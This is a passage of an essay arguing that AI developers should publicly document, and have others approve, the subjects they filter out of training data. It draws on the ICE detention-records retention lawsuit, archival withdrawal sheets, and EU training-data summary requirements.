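An American agency that wants to destroy a class of records first proposes a schedule. Staff at the National Archives appraise the records, and the public can comment. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, then decides whether the records have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to keep. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) in the immigration case explains these rules. It also describes the National Archives' policy, which gives appraisers a list of questions, starting with how significant the records are for research. To answer that one, staff must consider how researchers use the records now and try to infer how they might use them later.

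Organisations also log what they destroy. Under NHS England's schedule, hospitals keep destruction certificates for 20 years. For a digital record, they can keep a "stub" that describes the deleted file.

The division makes sense because each party knows something different. The agency understands its records but may find them embarrassing. Archivists know what historians tend to need, and outsiders may know of uses that neither has thought of.

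### The detention records

In October 2015 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, proposed a retention schedule for 11 kinds of records about its detainees. These included files on sexual assaults, reviews of deaths, and records of calls to a phone line for questions and complaints.

The National Archives' appraiser was at first more willing than ICE to let the death reviews be destroyed. ICE wanted to keep them permanently, but the appraiser thought about 50 years would be enough, because the reviews did not document significant actions by federal officials, the rights of US citizens or the national experience. ICE then proposed 20 years.

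In a four-page memo in June 2017, the appraiser recommended approving the schedule. The appraiser dismissed several classes of records as having "little or no research value" without explaining why, and did not assess the research value of the sexual assault files.

The National Archives then invited comments and received about 25,000, a record number according to the National Archives' *ICE Detainee Records Schedule Nears Completion* (2019). About 95% of them came through a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. The National Archives responded by changing several retention periods.

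| Class | ICE's first proposal | After the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | 20 years | 25 years |
| Files on detainees held apart from others | 3 years | 7 years |
| Calls to the telephone line | 5 years | 7 years |
| Death reviews | Permanent, later cut to 20 years | Permanent for one office's files, 20 years for another's |

In a second round of comments in 2019, two professors at Durham University in England submitted their own paper based on freedom-of-information requests to detention centres. They explained that they had already used the kinds of records ICE wanted to destroy. The National Archives replied that it expected research use to be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future", but gave no reasons. It approved the schedule that December.

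The American Historical Association sued in March 2020, along with another historians' society and a watchdog group. The association says ICE agreed that month not to destroy the records while the case continued.

A year later Judge Amit Mehta struck down the approval for five classes, including the sexual assault files and the 20-year death reviews. The law and its own policy required the National Archives to consider research value, but it had given a conclusion with no explanation. Mehta wrote that he might have accepted this if nobody had challenged it, but commenters had described specific uses for all five classes. He upheld the approval for a sixth class, reports of escapes, because nobody had made a specific case for keeping them.

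The checks caught a badly reasoned decision, but slowly and only because outsiders sued. More than five years passed between ICE's proposal and the ruling, and the historians and the watchdog group then spent another year recovering $60,779 in legal fees (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*). Mehta required the National Archives to reconsider its decision, but not to keep anything permanently. It could lawfully reach the same result if it gave better reasons.

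Mehta also pointed out that the National Archives had misjudged immigration records before. Many files on the enforcement of the Chinese Exclusion Act, which historians and genealogists would now consider priceless, no longer exist because people once thought they had little future value. Immigration officials had also destroyed some records in the mistaken belief that other files summarised or duplicated them. Mehta therefore told the National Archives to consider what the original detention records contained that the summaries did not.

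A developer that invited comments on a planned exclusion could learn from two parts of the ruling. Mehta relied on what commenters had written about particular classes and did not count the comments. This is sensible now that anyone can generate thousands of comments with a language model. The escape reports show that consultation mainly protects what somebody speaks up for. Most people who would get worse answers because of a virology filter are unlikely to comment on it.

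The public could comment only because the schedule described each class of records. A reader could learn that a sexual assault file might contain police reports, summaries of medical examinations and video, without learning anything about a particular detainee.

### What archivists leave for the reader

Someone who opens a box at an American presidential library may find a form listing documents that archivists have removed. This withdrawal sheet gives each document's type, its title or correspondents, its date, and a code for why it was removed, such as national security or a condition set by the donor. The reader then knows that the document exists and can ask for a review. Without the sheet, the reader might assume it never existed.

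Archivists also write a finding aid, a guide to a whole collection that explains who created the records, how they reached the archive, how they are arranged and who may see them. The international standard for archival description, ISAD(G), has a field for what archivists have destroyed or plan to destroy. A reader of the Michigan medical dean's letters could learn from such a note that archivists had removed more than half of them as routine. The reader would then not take the small number of surviving catalogue requests as evidence that few people wanted to study there.

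Finding aids include provenance, which archivists now interpret more broadly than they once did. Traditionally, they kept one creator's records together and in their original order, so that readers could see how each document related to the rest. The archival scholar Tom Nesmith extended provenance to include the society in which a record was made. His example was a fur trader's journal from 1802–03, written on birchbark. The trader wrote it, but the practice of writing on bark came from Indigenous people, and the family and editors who later handled the journal also affected how readers understand it.

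### A withdrawal sheet for a model

A developer could publish a similar statement for each subject it excludes. The example below is invented, and only approved reviewers would see the details in its second column.

| Public statement | Kept under restriction |
|---|---|
| Subject: methods for making pathogens more dangerous | The terms and example papers that define the boundary |
| Reason: possible help with causing an epidemic | The detailed assessment of what someone could do |
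| Method: removal of whole documents before pretraining | The classifier and its threshold |
| Amount: 0.9% of documents | The removed documents |
| Effect: scores on tests of the subject and of general biology, with and without the filter | Dangerous test questions and answers |
| Approval: who agreed, when, and the date of the next review | Parts of the discussion that reveal dangerous details |

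Few users would read such a statement, so the model should also be able to tell users when the developer has deliberately excluded a subject from its training data. A filtered model will not do this unless the developer arranges it, because the remaining text does not show what the developer removed. It may guess instead, as Rathi and Radford's models did when they gave nonsensical answers about bone cysts.

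The simplest solution is to list the excluded subjects in the instructions a model receives at the start of each conversation. A developer could also fine-tune the model on questions about those subjects, with answers that explain the gap. Rathi and Radford's experiments with refusals suggest that this training would work better for a whole subject than for one part of it. A model that lacks only part of virology might therefore warn users about questions it could have answered well. Needless warnings are a nuisance, but they do less harm than a confident wrong answer about infection control.

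A good notice would also distinguish between missing and restricted knowledge. Someone who asks Claude Fable a restricted question learns that an older model is answering instead, and can find out how to apply for fuller access. If the developer has filtered the subject out, applying won't help, so the notice should suggest another source, such as a specialist library. In either case, the notice can name only the subject, whereas a withdrawal sheet identifies each missing item.

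### What Anthropic says it leaves out

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives much less detail than a finding aid about what was removed. Under training data, the only filtering methods Anthropic names are "deduplication and classification." It used the same words for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. A developer could truthfully use this description whether it had removed all of virology or only spam.

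The card discloses more about the lack of cyber training, which at least gives outsiders a claim to examine. The appendix also includes blocklists for two benchmarks, so the company evidently does not consider every exclusion list too sensitive to publish.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers must describe their public and private datasets, web crawling, user data and machine-written data. They must also list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

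The Commission mainly wanted to help people enforce their rights over material that went in. It asks much less about what developers took out:

- **Copyright.** Developers must explain how they respect owners' refusals to allow text and data mining.
- **Illegal content.** They must give a general description of how they remove it, but need not reveal trade secrets. The Commission specifically leaves out "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable.
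- **Public datasets.** If a developer used only part of a large public dataset, it must describe its general approach to choosing that part.
- **Anything else.** Developers may add other information about data processing if they wish.

A bomb-making manual written for terrorists could count as illegal content, but a published virology paper normally would not. A developer could therefore remove thousands of such papers without mentioning them under the heading for illegal content. Readers also can't work out how much a filter removed, because developers report the size of their data after processing, and only in very broad ranges. For text, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens.

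Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, reveals almost nothing about excluded subjects. Its one sentence on illegal content mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic names Common Crawl as a public source but does not explain whether it used the whole dataset or how it chose a part. Where it could have volunteered more about data processing, it wrote "Not applicable".

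*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, presents their method for grading these summaries. The method assesses 242 points of detail, covering both how open a summary is and how far people can use it to exercise their rights. In January 2026 the researchers could find only five summaries. The AI Accountability Lab now publishes the grades on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which lists 80 summaries and 46 models whose required summaries the lab could not find.

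The lab gave the Opus 5 summary 56% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+). The section on data processing scored 90% for transparency, the highest of any section, although it contains nothing about dangerous subjects. The lab graded answers against the Commission's form, so a summary can score well in that section without mentioning an exclusion the form doesn't cover. Some developers did much better overall. Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries.

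The Commission could make the form more useful by asking which subjects a developer deliberately reduced, why, by what method, and how much text it removed. The developer could answer these questions without publishing its classifier.

### Datasheets and the debate over provenance

AI researchers have their own form of finding aid. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet explaining why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. One question is whether the creators kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version. For a filtered corpus, the answer would show whether the developer could restore material it had wrongly removed.

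Datasheets normally describe a dataset, but users need to know about the model. One model may learn from hundreds of datasets, and its developer may filter the data further when combining them. The developer would need to include the important exclusions from each datasheet in a statement about the finished model.

Archivists and AI researchers have been borrowing each other's ideas about documentation. *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets* (Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues, 2023) adapts the datasheet for the digitised collections of libraries, archives and museums. *New Open-Access Article* (Pejathaya, 2026) summarises an argument by Frances Corry, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, in the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society*. Corry holds that archival ideas about provenance already influence how AI researchers document data, and that archives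 could now learn from that documentation. Archives usually describe what is in a collection, but they could tell readers more about how it came to exist.

This suggestion is useful because finding aids often say little about the archivists' own choices. But archival scholars have criticised how AI researchers use the word "provenance". Researchers often want to trace a dataset to a single owner, partly to settle who holds the copyright. A record of the owner alone would leave out most of what matters about the birchbark journal. It would also leave out the workers who labelled examples for a filter, whose judgements about what was dangerous or offensive helped determine what a model could learn.

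Scholars in this debate also point out that good documentation takes more than a form. Someone has to investigate where material came from, interpret conflicting evidence and keep the account up to date. A company that adopts a datasheet but gives nobody time to complete it will probably get answers as vague as "deduplication and classification".

Archives also face this problem when AI companies ask to train on their collections. Lo (2026), in *Memory Without Origin*, argues that an archive should treat such a request as a decision about its care of the collection, not as an ordinary request for access. A system that looks up documents when it answers a question can show where the information came from, and the archive can later remove a document. Current training methods allow neither, so Lo wants archives to set conditions in a contract before training begins. For example, an archive could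 require the developer to record which collections it used and which parts it left out.

### Would a public list help attackers?

The main objection to publishing exclusions is that attackers could use the list to learn what experts fear most. If a developer disclosed that it had removed 14 papers on one obscure laboratory technique, it would point anyone with bad intentions to those papers. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it is a strong reason to keep item-level lists secret.

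The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to hide the general subjects that a developer has filtered out. The US government already publishes a list of "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins whose possession it regulates. An attacker would learn very little from a statement that a developer had filtered out methods for making pathogens more dangerous. As a working rule, a developer could describe each subject in no more detail than governments already use in public.

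Archivists do much the same. ICE's schedule publicly described classes of records, but the files stayed closed. Withdrawal sheets give more detail by describing individual documents, but archivists can leave out a title that would reveal a secret.

Sometimes even a general description reveals too much. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records about its efforts to suppress stories on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency refused to confirm or deny that the records existed. A developer might be justified in doing the same for a newly discovered danger that nobody has discussed publicly. It could put the entry in a confidential annex, publish the number of entries, and let an outside reviewer read them.

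The developer could also publish a hash of the annex, a code computed from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. A reviewer could later use the hash to check that the developer had not rewritten its reasons after something went wrong.

Secrecy can protect a business as well as the public. The Commission designed its form to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". A competitor might well profit from knowing a developer's classifier or its exact mixture of sources. It would gain much less from knowing that the developer had filtered out a subject, so commercial secrecy does not justify failing to tell users about the filtering.

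A model's own notices also create a risk, though a smaller one. Someone could ask thousands of questions and use the replies to map the filter's boundary. Broad notices would make that map less precise, and the same person could learn much of the boundary anyway from which questions the model answered badly.

### Who could approve an exclusion?

A developer often gains or loses from what it chooses to exclude. Its interests could affect its decisions on each of the main grounds for withholding material, so for each ground the table suggests a different party to approve them.

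| Ground | Developer's possible interest | Who could approve the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Filtering too little, to keep the model good at science | Government specialists and outside biologists |
| Private facts | Keeping data that would be expensive to find and remove | A data protection regulator |
| Copyright | Using work without paying for it | The rights holder, or a court in a dispute |
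| Benchmark answers | Leaving them in to raise scores | The benchmark's makers |
| Writing about AI misbehaviour | Removing criticism of the company | An outside panel that includes journalists and historians |
| Restricted community knowledge | Avoiding the work of consultation | The community concerned |

The fifth row is the most awkward, because a filter that removes accounts of misbehaving AI could easily remove accurate reporting on the developer's own failures. Even if nobody intended this, users would have good reason to suspect that it was deliberate. The developer should still propose the exclusion, since it knows its data and models best, but someone else should approve it.

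The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being a general approver. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own tests and request changes (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the office checks whether developers meet their obligations, and has no role in approving exclusions before training.

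Martino Lena sees a more basic gap. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Exclusions would fit well in this taxonomy. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which might let officials question an exclusion before the company trains a model.

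But governments have their own interests. ICE and the National Archives both belong to the US executive branch, and the archivists initially gave ICE most of what it wanted. A government with power over training data might also try to remove information about a massacre or a political movement. An approver should therefore be allowed to act only on grounds fixed in advance and be required to publish its reasons. A court could then check those reasons, as Mehta did, without deciding for itself how dangerous a virus is.

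Approval would also have to be much faster than it was for the detention records. ICE waited more than four years for its schedule, while AI developers sometimes release new models weeks apart. An approver could save time by ruling on a class of knowledge once and applying the decision to every model until the next review. In an emergency, the developer could impose a restriction first and seek approval afterwards. The restriction would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the approver confirmed it or extended it to finish the review.
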